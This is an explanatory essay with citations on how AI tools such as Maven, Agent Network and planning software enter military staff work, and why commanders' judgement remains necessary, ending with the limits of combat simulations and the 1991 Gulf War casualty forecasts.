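# Why human judgement is retained in strategic military decisions informed by AI

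## Who decides in war, and where AI enters the decision

Military decision-making is the work of turning a political aim into orders that forces can carry out. Most armed forces follow a written procedure for it. Political leaders set the aim, a staff of officers prepares options, and a commander chooses one and answers for it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of the staff's work. It sorts intelligence reports, drafts plans, simulates how a campaign might unfold and writes first drafts of orders. According to E-International Relations (2022), the US Department of Defense has wanted AI and automated data processing in command since at least the 1960s, and in the 1980s its research agency ran a decade-long programme that aimed, among other things, to help commanders make sense of a battle. The current scale of use is new. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports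 that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI, has reached 1.5 million users.

The officers who promote these tools insist that the commander stays. "Artificial intelligence is not designed to replace the commander," the retired US Army general Neil Thurgood told a symposium in May 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *LANPAC 2026* (2026). His statement describes the tools' design but does not explain why the commander should stay. Some of the usual reasons rest on what machines cannot yet do. For example, a model may misjudge how long an enemy's soldiers will go on fighting, and a better model might get it right. Other reasons would hold even if a machine never made mistakes, such as the fact that a court can try a commander for a crime but not a program. The two kinds of reason need to be separated because those based on a defect will no longer apply once engineers fix it.

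### Three levels of decision

Soldiers class decisions as tactical, operational or strategic, depending on what is being decided. A tactical decision concerns how to win one engagement, as when a company commander chooses between crossing a river before dark and waiting for artillery. An operational decision arranges many engagements and movements into a campaign. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's main planning manual, gives a worked example in which the commander of a joint task force must decide when to move troops and equipment to an alternate logistics base. A strategic decision is about whether to fight, for what aim, how far to escalate or when to stop. NATO's members face one when they consider whether to respond to a crisis with force.

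Neither the rank of the person deciding nor the size of the explosion determines whether a decision is tactical or strategic. A strike on a single building is tactical in most wars, but if the building is in a country that has so far stayed out of the fighting, the choice to hit it is strategic, even if a fairly junior officer makes it. A tool that lists targets quickly, such as the one reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026), could make a strategic choice look routine to an officer.

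In rough outline, NATO's member governments give political direction through the North Atlantic Council. They task the strategic commander with assessing the crisis and developing military response options, normally alongside non-military ones. Commanders one level down have one formal opportunity to influence those options, through the advice they send up. Detailed planning starts only after a military option has been selected. The political level also sets the conditions for ending the operation, so the commander does not have sole control over either entering a war or stopping it. Between those two decisions, staffs do the preparation and make recommendations, and commanders choose.

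Commanders also delegate many decisions. Under what NATO calls mission command, a senior commander states the intent and leaves subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Keeping human judgement has therefore never meant that one general decides everything. Unlike a program, however, these subordinates hold command authority of their own, which is the lawful power to give orders and the duty to answer for them.

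### From mission to order

NATO divides planning into seven steps, and The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial guide to US doctrine, lists the same seven under slightly different names. AI has been used in most of these steps, at least in trials.

Planning begins when a directive arrives from above, or when the commander sees a crisis coming. The commander and staff work out how much time they have and what they already know, and the commander gives initial guidance. In the next step, mission analysis, the staff establishes what the force must achieve and within what limits. It also builds the intelligence estimate, a picture of the terrain, the population and the enemy. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army Command and General Staff College that tried AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks towards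 a goal) at this step. The experiment compared a staff of 14 students with a team of two students and their agents.

The staff then writes several courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, with the forces it needs and the order in which they act. In July 2026 US Army researchers took an experimental program for this step to a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The program generates and compares courses of action, and leaders can direct it by drawing on a shared map. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a release from DVIDS, the US military's own news service, gives the goal as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds.

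Next the staff tests each option in a wargame. One side makes a move, officers who play the enemy react, the first side counters, and the group assesses what would probably have happened before starting the next cycle. Ideally the staff plays each option twice, once against the enemy's most likely course of action and once against the most dangerous one. This takes time and people, so planners want software for it. At the staff college, 32 students used an AI agent that students and instructors had built in little more than a week. They fed it details of their plan and received about a page and a half of results per turn. They got through nine turns in a day, compared with about two in the usual game with dice, according to DVIDS's *More than a buzzword*. A US Army command in Vicenza, Italy, also used AI tools in the wargaming phase of a readiness exercise in September 2025, according to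 *The Army’s New Intel Playbook* (2025).

The comparison of nine turns with two measures speed. In its account, the Army also credits the agent with exposing blind spots in the students' plans, and that may well be right, but a staff could play nine turns quickly and still learn the wrong lessons. NATO is cautious even about wargames that people run by hand. It holds that a result neither validates nor invalidates a course of action, and that planners should treat it as a data point about risk and opportunity.

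After the wargame, the staff compares the options against criteria the commander set beforehand. It recommends the option most likely to succeed within the risk and the losses of lives, equipment and money that the commander will accept. The recommendation therefore already includes the commander's judgement about how much risk and loss success is worth.

Under NATO's procedure, the commander then decides, drawing on the staff's recommendation and on their own estimate, experience and judgement. The commander may accept an option as it stands, change it, merge it with another, or ask the staff to develop a new one, and should explain the reasons, including the risks accepted.

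The staff turns the chosen option into a plan and orders. Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described how they used AI throughout this sequence during a training rotation in Louisiana, in an account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Their tool turned a transcript of what the staff had said into a draft order in the correct format in half an hour. The brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours.

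Planning continues after an order is issued. The staff prepares branches for the "what if?" cases within a phase and sequels for what comes after it, and revises the plan as events overtake it. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) of Scale AI, a company that sells planning software, complain about plans that take two years to write and then sit in binders. They forecast "living plans" that their company's software would keep up to date after running thousands of simulations overnight.

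Most of this evidence comes from classrooms and exercises, and a brigade works at the tactical level. It shows that software can speed up a staff, but it shows much less about the quality of the decisions that follow and nothing about decisions on war and peace. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) study the Army's trials of generative AI in planning and call its true impact on human thinking and decision making "unexplored".

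### Tools, weapons, simulations and games

All the software in the planning sequence is decision support, which means it supplies information, forecasts or recommendations to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. These weapons have drawn most of the public attention, partly because campaigns against them use the imagery of "killer robots", while data processing and planning tools are less visible. The planning tools matter more for strategic decisions, because a forecast of how a war would go may strongly influence the people who decide whether their country enters it.

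With a human *in* the loop, a machine waits for a person to approve each action, while with a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. US Army Cyber Command, which defends and attacks computer networks, is deciding task by task which arrangement to use. According to MeriTalk (2026), its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that all of its AI agents' work still had a human in the loop, and that the command would give the agents more autonomy as they proved reliable. The Army was also about to award contracts for software that would respond to intruders autonomously, within parameters a human operator sets.

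These terms fit a machine that acts, but they fit a planning tool rather badly. A plan has no effect until someone orders it, so a commander who uses planning software is always in the loop, even if they sign the plan without reading it. Advocates of "meaningful human control" therefore ask for more than a signature. They want the person to have enough understanding, time and power for the decision to be their own.

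People also tend to confuse simulations with wargames. A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates the outcome of fighting from stated inputs and rules. In a wargame, by NATO's definition, people make decisions and respond to the consequences. An analyst can rerun a simulation with the same inputs and settings and get the same result, or change one input to see what difference it makes. Nobody can rerun a wargame exactly, because the players have learned from it. Wargames can draw on simulations, but NATO treats the simulation results as one factor among several. The results indicate trends, depend on the quality of the starting figures, and come from models that simplify reality, above all where the two sides fight in very different ways. AI blurs the distinction between simulations and wargames. In the staff college's game, students chose the moves and a program worked out the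 consequences, while in other experiments a language model also acts as a player.

American sources may now call AI "super intelligence" or "SI", which can mislead readers. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", that directs federal agencies to use these terms in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers use "super intelligence" for a machine that surpasses people at every mental task, but the order, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, adopts the existing definition of AI in US law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. When Eubank told the same October conference that "SI is real", he was talking about AI of the kind his command already runs.

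### A decision as the output of a process

A 2022 essay in E-International Relations describes decisions as "process outputs" rather than single moments, so whatever goes into the process affects what comes out. If software takes part in the process, its design shapes the result even when a person makes the final choice.

The decision to move NATO's logistics base shows how this can happen. The manual sets out the decision in a table. One side lists the facts about the enemy that would trigger it: a high threat of ground attack that has degraded the main base for more than two weeks. The other side lists what must be true of friendly forces: the alternate base is ready, the host nation can guard it, and the commander has authority to move. If all the conditions hold, the staff recommends the move. Suppose a program reads the intelligence reports and rates the threat. If it rates the threat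 as moderate, the condition fails and nobody brings the question to the commander, who therefore doesn't make the decision despite still having the authority to do so. Something similar happens when a program leaves an option off the list, or when it tests a risky plan in a wargame against an enemy that is too easy to beat.

Human staffs also influence the decision when officers drop options they dislike or intelligence sections misjudge threats. The essay cites a concern, older than the current tools, that listing decision points in advance can make command rigid. So AI's influence on the process does not prove that the commander has lost control of it. NATO's procedure protects the commander's role at several stages by letting them give guidance at the start, set criteria before the options are compared, and demand a new option at the end. Those protections work with a human staff partly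 because the commander can ask an intelligence officer why the threat is only moderate, and can judge the answer by what they know of the officer. If a program's workings are opaque, or it fails without warning in a situation unlike its training data, the commander may get a fluent answer and have little basis for judging it.

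## How AI turns intelligence into options for a commander

A commander's ability to check a machine's advice depends partly on how the information was processed before it reached the screen. In the US forces, much of that information now passes through the Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, the platform probably has about 80,000 users, and US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran.

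Maven is mainly a tool for finding and striking targets, so most of the decisions it supports are tactical or operational. But it is the best-documented example of how raw data becomes a list of options, and producing a forecast for a head of government would require much the same steps.

### From sensor to map

The first step is collection, in which the software mostly receives and stores data. The version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents can all feed a targeting decision. People have already chosen where to send the drones and which signals to intercept, but no staff could look through all the results. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. Anything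 the sensors miss will be absent from every later step, and an enemy can mislead them with decoys or false signals.

Software then searches the images for objects, using patterns it learned from examples that people labelled by hand. The first training set had 150,000 labelled images by December 2017, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. The software labels each likely match and draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. Trajectory's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that, a week into Maven's first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. A Navy and Marine Corps tool then calculated each object's coordinates and plotted them on a map.

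That figure is years old and current accuracy is probably higher, but detection software still tends to fail when conditions change. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of a program that learned to recognise tanks in winter or European scenes and then has to find them in a desert. Such programs attach a confidence score to each label, but the score can be high even when the label is wrong. Even a correct label leaves out most of what the image shows. A box marked "truck" gives only the type of object and its position. If a family is loading furniture into the truck, the commander learns of it only if somebody looks at the image.

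The next step, fusion, matches reports from different sensors and puts them on one map, so that a radar return and a yellow box can become a single entry. Engineers first have to connect the sources and reconcile their formats, and someone has to decide who may see what. Fusion saves staffs a lot of time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Fusion also prevents some dangerous mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who keep their target lists in separate spreadsheets and slides. If one copy is out of date, a building may stay on the target list after someone has moved it to the no-strike list.

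A merged entry can look more certain than the reports behind it, especially if two of them disagreed. Some of the inputs are also poor. Army units, for example, report their ammunition stocks in a format with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, but a program that reads those reports will still display an exact number of shells.

### From map to options

Large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, now do some of the summarizing. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the US agency for satellite intelligence, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. They can also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends. According to GZERO Media (2026), Manson reports that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models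 and 5,000 afterwards.

At this step, people supply the documents, the instructions and the connection to the databases. Omissions from the summary are harder to notice than a missed vehicle. If the instructions don't specify what decision the summary is for, the model may leave out facts that matter for that decision. It may also drop an analyst's doubts, so that a guess from one source reads like an established fact. The summary presents an interpretation of enemy intentions in the same fluent prose as a vehicle count, which is close to a measurement.

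Air planning is the clearest example of how options are generated, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe it stage by stage. The standard cycle takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the start of the missions. In the first 12 hours, planners turn strategic guidance into directions for the air force. The staff then spends about a day developing and prioritising targets. In an overlapping 30-hour stage, planners choose a weapon for each target, find aircraft that can carry it, and fit all the missions into one schedule with tankers and escorts. Writing the detailed orders takes another six hours.

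Software suits some of this work much better than the rest. Scheduling aircraft resembles the parcel routing that FedEx and Amazon do every day, and an algorithm could produce a schedule in minutes. With human review, the job might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software could reliably choose the weapons and plan the individual missions, which they leave to experienced people. They also don't propose automating the first 12 hours, which are mainly strategic planning, so the automation begins after somebody has decided what the air campaign is for. Nobody has built the complete system they propose.

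A scheduling program also needs a list of targets, an order of priority, and data on what each weapon and aircraft can do, and it searches combinations of these. It may find a better way to hit 40 targets, but it will not generate the option of leaving them alone for a week while diplomats talk unless someone has included that option. Language models depend less on a fixed list of options, and researchers have tried them for this step too. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines one such experimental system, COA-GPT.

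Maven also ranks options. Once a user has selected a target, an algorithm proposes aircraft or other units that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Suppose one aircraft can arrive in eight minutes with barely enough fuel, and another in twelve minutes with plenty. Which one ranks first depends on how the designers weighted speed against fuel margin, so the ranking contains a judgement about acceptable risk that they made before the operation began. An officer who sees only the order of the list can't tell whether the top two were nearly equal.

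Maven displays the processed intelligence in one interface, where the user can select a target, compare options, order the strike and watch its effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems. Several headquarters under three- and four-star officers now brief their commanders directly from Maven instead of from slides. This can recover some of the information dropped in earlier steps, because a commander who doubts a symbol on the map can ask to see the image behind it, which a printed slide doesn't allow. But it helps only if the commander has time to ask and some reason to doubt the symbol.

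### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used about 20 people, while the Iraq cell drew on more than 2,000 staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) calls the 2,000 "support staff", which suggests that many of them supplied information rather than choosing targets.

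The comparison concerns how efficiently each cell found targets, prioritised them and assigned them to units that could fire. The Iraq cell did this in a war, while the corps did it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with live rounds against practice targets. Satellites and networks also improved in the two decades between the two cells, so AI can't account for the whole saving. The corps's first experiment, in August 2020, went rather badly, and soldiers and developers then improved the system in 90-day cycles. When changes in the weather made the detection algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to correct it.

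Even with those allowances, a reduction of that size is impressive, but it concerns the speed and cost of targeting, which is also how the general who championed the project judged its progress. The exercises didn't test whether striking the targets would have brought a war closer to its political aim. Stanley (2026) told a congressional committee that the question about AI-enabled warfare was no longer "whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, counters that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Both can be right, because a tool may demonstrably speed up a staff's work without anyone having measured its effect on the outcome of a campaign.

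### Agent Network and GenAI.mil

Maven mostly responds to user requests, whereas Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, works continuously. Its agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir supplies the underlying command software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, supplies the technology for coordinating agents. The US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners in the project. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the office that leads it the "Super Intelligence Office", but existing programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

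The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". But the agents determine which options the commander sees. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses will include "predictive targeting", which presumably depends on forecasts of what an enemy will do as well as sightings. The official announcement promises rigorous testing during development but gives no results. For now, the claim about seconds describes what the department wants from the system.

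GenAI.mil has the more ordinary purpose of giving staff access to commercial language models. It offered Google's Gemini first, in December 2025, and the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026. According to department releases quoted by Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, the models are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and ChatGPT Mil is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A planner can use it to draft the supply annex of a plan but not to interpret a secret intelligence report. According to Fortune (2026), only 80,000 Pentagon staff were using commercial AI tools in December 2025, and use has grown rapidly since then, with little evidence on whether the work is any good.

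The models that process secret material run on separate, classified networks. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on these networks, and it supplied Maven's language functions. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to allow any lawful use, then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products removed from national security systems. In August a federal judge ruled the designation illegal. The dispute shows that the tools a commander's staff use can depend on terms that a supplier and a ministry negotiate without the commander.

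### The Nellis planning experiment

The most direct comparison of machine and human planners took place in Las Vegas in September 2025, when the US Air Force's Shadow Operations Center-Nellis ran the third in a series of experiments called DASH. Press reports often mix up its figures with those from the second experiment. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that in the second, staff officers produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten. The widely quoted claim that AI plans "400 times faster" also comes from the second experiment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the machine plans from that experiment would have worked, while the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says the software was about as accurate as the human teams.

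*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, by Henley, is the Air Force's own account of the third experiment. Six industry teams and one Air Force team supplied software, which officers and other personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain used on problems such as long-range strikes and moving aircraft to a new base. The software generated courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators found 97% of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid. People without the tools typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, also described the machines as up to 90% faster. That would mean about two minutes rather than under one, so the speed figures are only approximate.

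Comparing the best tool's 97% with typical human performance of 48% favours the machines, and Henley gives no rate for the other tools. Ohlund added more qualifications in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the winning tool had first cleaned the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The human planners got the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents and had to remember them under time pressure.

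Most of these planners had trained for air operations, and the organisers deliberately gave them problems outside that training, such as an unexplained electromagnetic signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners used unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and weapons data. War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, points out that the event was a two-week sprint. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

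The result still has some value, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that keeps track of every number in the briefing has an advantage in war as well as in the experiment. The team also observed no hallucinations, meaning confident but invented output. But the experiment can't show how the same tools would perform on the incomplete and partly false data of an actual campaign, or how an experienced staff would have done with familiar problems.

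War on the Rocks explains "viable" as meaning that a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. The software also took account of risk, timing and routes. These factors all concern whether the aircraft can get there with the right equipment and do the job. One of the problems was to protect a disabled Navy ship adrift. If the government's aim were to recover the ship without starting a war, and a neighbour's patrol boats were circling it, a plan to sink the boats could pass every test of fuel, timing and force and still defeat that aim.

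The software would discard the plan if its instructions included the ban on attacking the boats, and human planners need the same guidance. But somebody first has to foresee the case and decide that avoiding war matters more than the safety of the ship. A viability score contains no information about that decision, whether the score is 97% or 100%.

### Conditions for good use

Probasco and colleagues set out conditions for using decision-support systems in a 2025 brief for CSET. They want commanders to know what a system is for and where it will probably fail. They distinguish predictions based on physical laws, such as the path of a missile, from predictions of what people will do, for which accurate models and direct observations are lacking. Commanders may trust a tool too much on the second kind because it does well on the first. Probasco and colleagues consider some uncertainty irreducible,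 including what the enemy will do, and conclude that such questions still need human judgement.

If uncertainty about the enemy's intentions is irreducible, it limits human commanders as well as programs, so it doesn't support the conclusion on its own. The brief's point about data is stronger support. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so a program has few relevant examples to learn from, and its information depends on which sensors were available and how well the enemy deceived them. Intelligence officers can draw on a wider knowledge of the country and the people involved. That advantage might shrink as models improve, so it is one of the reasons for retaining human judgement that rest on a defect in current models.

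The practical advice is to treat software much like dangerous equipment. Commanders should authorise it for a stated time, place and purpose. Operators should train on its limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination. Units should renew their certification regularly, and each should have an officer who records the system's errors and the users' mistakes, as safety officers already record accidents. A unit following this advice would try the winning tool from Nellis on uncleaned data before relying on it.

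These are mostly recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, which sets out the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander.

### Smaller staffs and lost expertise

If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, armies will ask whether they still need the other officers. A strategy scholar and Army reservist argues in an essay published by American University (2025) that headquarters still follow the pattern of Napoleon's and have grown so large that they spend much of their effort on coordination. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* adds that China plans to attack American command networks with cyber operations, jamming and long-range missiles, which makes large central staffs vulnerable. A small headquarters needs less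 equipment, gives off fewer radio signals and can move before drones find it. This may be the best argument for cutting staffs, since it concerns their survival and would hold even if the software were only moderately good.

War on the Rocks recommends reducing the part of a headquarters that produces information, such as briefing slides and routine updates, while keeping most of the people who coordinate, challenge the analysis and take responsibility for it. The officer's job would change from building a plan to questioning one. War on the Rocks also proposes that the Pentagon try this in a single headquarters first.

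However, a large staff provides backup, because someone else knows the work if a network link fails or a section chief dies. A staff that has stopped planning without machines may be unable to start again when the data becomes unreliable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these tools, expect pressure on commanders to cut both people and time too far, because software speeds up gathering information much more than making difficult judgements. They also cite studies in which people who hand more of their thinking to AI score lower on tests of critical thinking, though the correlation doesn't show which causes which.

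Some commands are adding AI agents without cutting staff. US Army Cyber Command has mapped out a full team of agents to defend networks, and its commander describes this as a way to strengthen the workforce. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the human team checks the agents' work every day and retrains the agents when necessary. This arrangement keeps the team's expertise but reduces staffing less than replacing people would.

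The selective approach depends on experienced officers who can look at a polished plan and see that the tankers are in the wrong place or that the enemy would not react as the plan assumes. Officers usually learn this through years of the routine work that the software would take over. If the headquarters kept its present experts and cut the junior posts, the results might look excellent for a while. It would run short of capable officers once those experts retired, because their replacements would never have built a plan themselves.

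## How a combat simulation computes an outcome, and what it leaves out

Simulations like those that Scale AI promises could partly make up for lost planning experience if they tested plans reliably. Their reliability depends on how they calculate outcomes, which AI has changed less than one might expect. In 2017, many US Army simulations were still based on variants of equations from the First World War.

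### Inputs, rules and random draws

A combat simulation takes as inputs the units on each side, their positions and weapons, the terrain and the orders. Its rules then determine what happens when the units meet. One example is JANUS, which the US military built to train Army officers and the research institute RAND later used to study future weapons. According to Government Executive's *Pentagon war game simulations grow more complex* (2001), JANUS could track 3,000 tanks, aircraft and individual soldiers at once, and it used data from equipment tests to calculate who could see, shoot and kill whom.

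Suppose a Blue tank sights a Red one and, according to the data, has a 60% chance of hitting it at that distance. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.6, the program counts a hit and removes the Red tank. It then advances the battle by a few seconds and repeats the procedure until a stopping rule ends the battle. The output is a record of losses, time and ground gained.

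A second run with other random numbers would end differently, so analysts do many runs and report the spread. If Blue wins 700 of 1,000 runs, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. With 100,000 runs, the margin falls to about 0.3 points. But the extra runs only measure more exactly how often Blue wins *in the model*. If exhausted crews in a dust storm really hit 40% of the time and the model uses a different figure, all 100,000 runs contain the same mistake, and averaging them doesn't remove it. Changing the inputs between runs is more useful, though it can't show which values are right.

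Few organisations have the resources to play a wargame with human players many times. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) reports that most of the self-described analytic games its contributors reviewed had neither an adequate measure of statistical significance nor enough control games.

### Lanchester's square law

The equations from the First World War are the work of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and, independently, of M. Osipov in Russia. They describe two forces in which every soldier can fire at any enemy soldier. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red soldiers still fighting. Let b be the number of Red soldiers that one Blue soldier puts out of action per hour, and r the number of Blue soldiers that one Red soldier does. Then:

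dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Blue's losses per hour are the number of Red soldiers multiplied by the rate at which each of them scores. As Blue shrinks, it does less damage, so Red shrinks more slowly. One quantity stays constant throughout:

bB² − rR²

The quantity bB² − rR² stays constant during the fight, because the two terms in its rate of change, 2bB(−rR) − 2rR(−bB), cancel. If the quantity is positive, Blue wins a fight to the finish, and if it is negative, Red does. This is called the "square law" because troop numbers are squared but effectiveness is not. So to match an enemy with 20% more soldiers, a force needs soldiers who are 44% more effective.

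Suppose Blue has 1,000 troops and Red has 1,200, and they are equally effective. The difference between the squares of their strengths is 1,440,000 − 1,000,000 = 440,000. This difference stays constant during the battle, so when Blue reaches zero, the square of Red's strength is 440,000 and Red wins with about 663 troops left.

Few forces fight to the last soldier. If Blue quits after losing half its troops, the winner depends on the losses Red will bear. If Red quits after losing 20%, it stops at 960 soldiers, when Blue still has about 694, well above its own limit of 500. Red therefore loses, although it would have won a fight to the finish. If Red can bear losses of 40%, Blue reaches 500 first, when Red still has about 831 soldiers. By then Red has lost 369 of its 1,200, or about 31%, so it wins only if its breaking point is above that level.

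Nobody can measure Red's breaking point beforehand. Analysts can count Red's tanks from satellite images, but even Red's commander may not know how many losses the troops will accept. Adding random draws and running the simulation thousands of times would not help. With the breaking point set at 20%, Blue would win almost every run, and a planner could report near-certainty even though the 20% was a guess.

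This example is an illustration, not a validated model of battle. In real battles, soldiers often can't see anyone to shoot at, and units don't quit at a fixed percentage of losses. But a more realistic program still needs a rule for when each side stops. If it has none, its designers have in effect assumed that everyone fights to the end.

### Unknown numbers, missing rules and an enemy who adapts

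Red's breaking point is an unknown parameter, meaning the model includes it but nobody knows its value. Even ordinary technical values can be unknown. The wargame designer Jim Dunnigan told Government Executive that the military tests its weapons less than people think, and that often "when a number is needed, it is made up". A more detailed model needs more of these numbers. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper for the Pentagon, complained that most funders preferred detail anyway, and that the resulting models sometimes produced loss rates far higher than any in recorded history.

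A model can also lack a rule or have a wrong one, and perfect inputs do not correct this. JANUS's simulated soldiers never misunderstood an order, panicked or ran away, because the program had no rules for these behaviours. Davis and Blumenthal found that large wargames underestimated the effects of surprise, speed and flank attacks. Officers who played them came to believe, wrongly, that an offensive fails without a big advantage in numbers. Because the error had become part of their own judgement, it was harder for them to notice in the next program.

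Finally, the enemy may adapt to the plan. In most simulations, the enemy follows a script that an analyst wrote, and analysts tend to write what they would do themselves. Davis and Blumenthal cite exercises that limited Soviet forces to attack speeds Western officers thought reasonable, although Soviet doctrine called for faster ones. A program can search for the enemy's best reply, but only among the moves its rules allow. Other designers have human players or language models play the enemy, but both make errors of their own.

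Better intelligence may narrow the range of the unknown numbers, and research may supply some of the missing rules. An enemy who adapts is a problem for human forecasters too, so that problem alone isn't a reason to prefer them to simulations.

### Forecasts of losses in the 1991 Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and for five months soldiers, analysts and academics publicly forecast the casualties of a war to drive it out. The war began in January 1991 with 38 days of bombing, followed by a ground offensive of about 100 hours. US forces lost 148 killed and 467 wounded in action, according to the official figures in the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016). The institute continues the work of one of the forecasters, the retired colonel and military historian Trevor Dupuy. Most of the forecasts below come from the institute's companion piece, *Assessing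 the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

| Forecaster | Method | US killed and wounded | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon figures in the press, September 1990 | Computer models, according to the press | 20,000–30,000 | Not given |
| US Central Command medical staff, December 1990 | Not given | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | His own computer model | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
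| Barry Posen, MIT | Loss rates from Normandy and the Arab-Israeli wars | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 at the low end |
| Trevor Dupuy, preferred plan | His own model, fitted to past battles | About 5,800 | About 1,150 |
| E. B. Vandiver, US Army | Model with his own assumption about manoeuvre | Under 1,000 (Army only) | Not given |
| John Mearsheimer, University of Chicago | Comparison of the two armies, without a model | Not given | Under 1,000 |
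| **Actual losses** | | **615** | **148** |

The official forecasts were too high by a factor of more than 30. This comparison isn't quite fair to the early forecasts, which probably assumed a frontal attack by a single Army corps. Partly because such an attack looked so deadly, the Bush administration approved a larger force and a sweep around the Iraqi flank. The forecasts may have helped prevent the battle they described, and nobody can say how many casualties that battle would have caused. But the change of plan doesn't excuse the forecast by the Army's personnel command, which in mid-February, long after the change, still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of combat. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, a monograph by Anderson, a US Army officer, attributes similar overestimates by the Third Army's planners to the doctrine they worked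 from.

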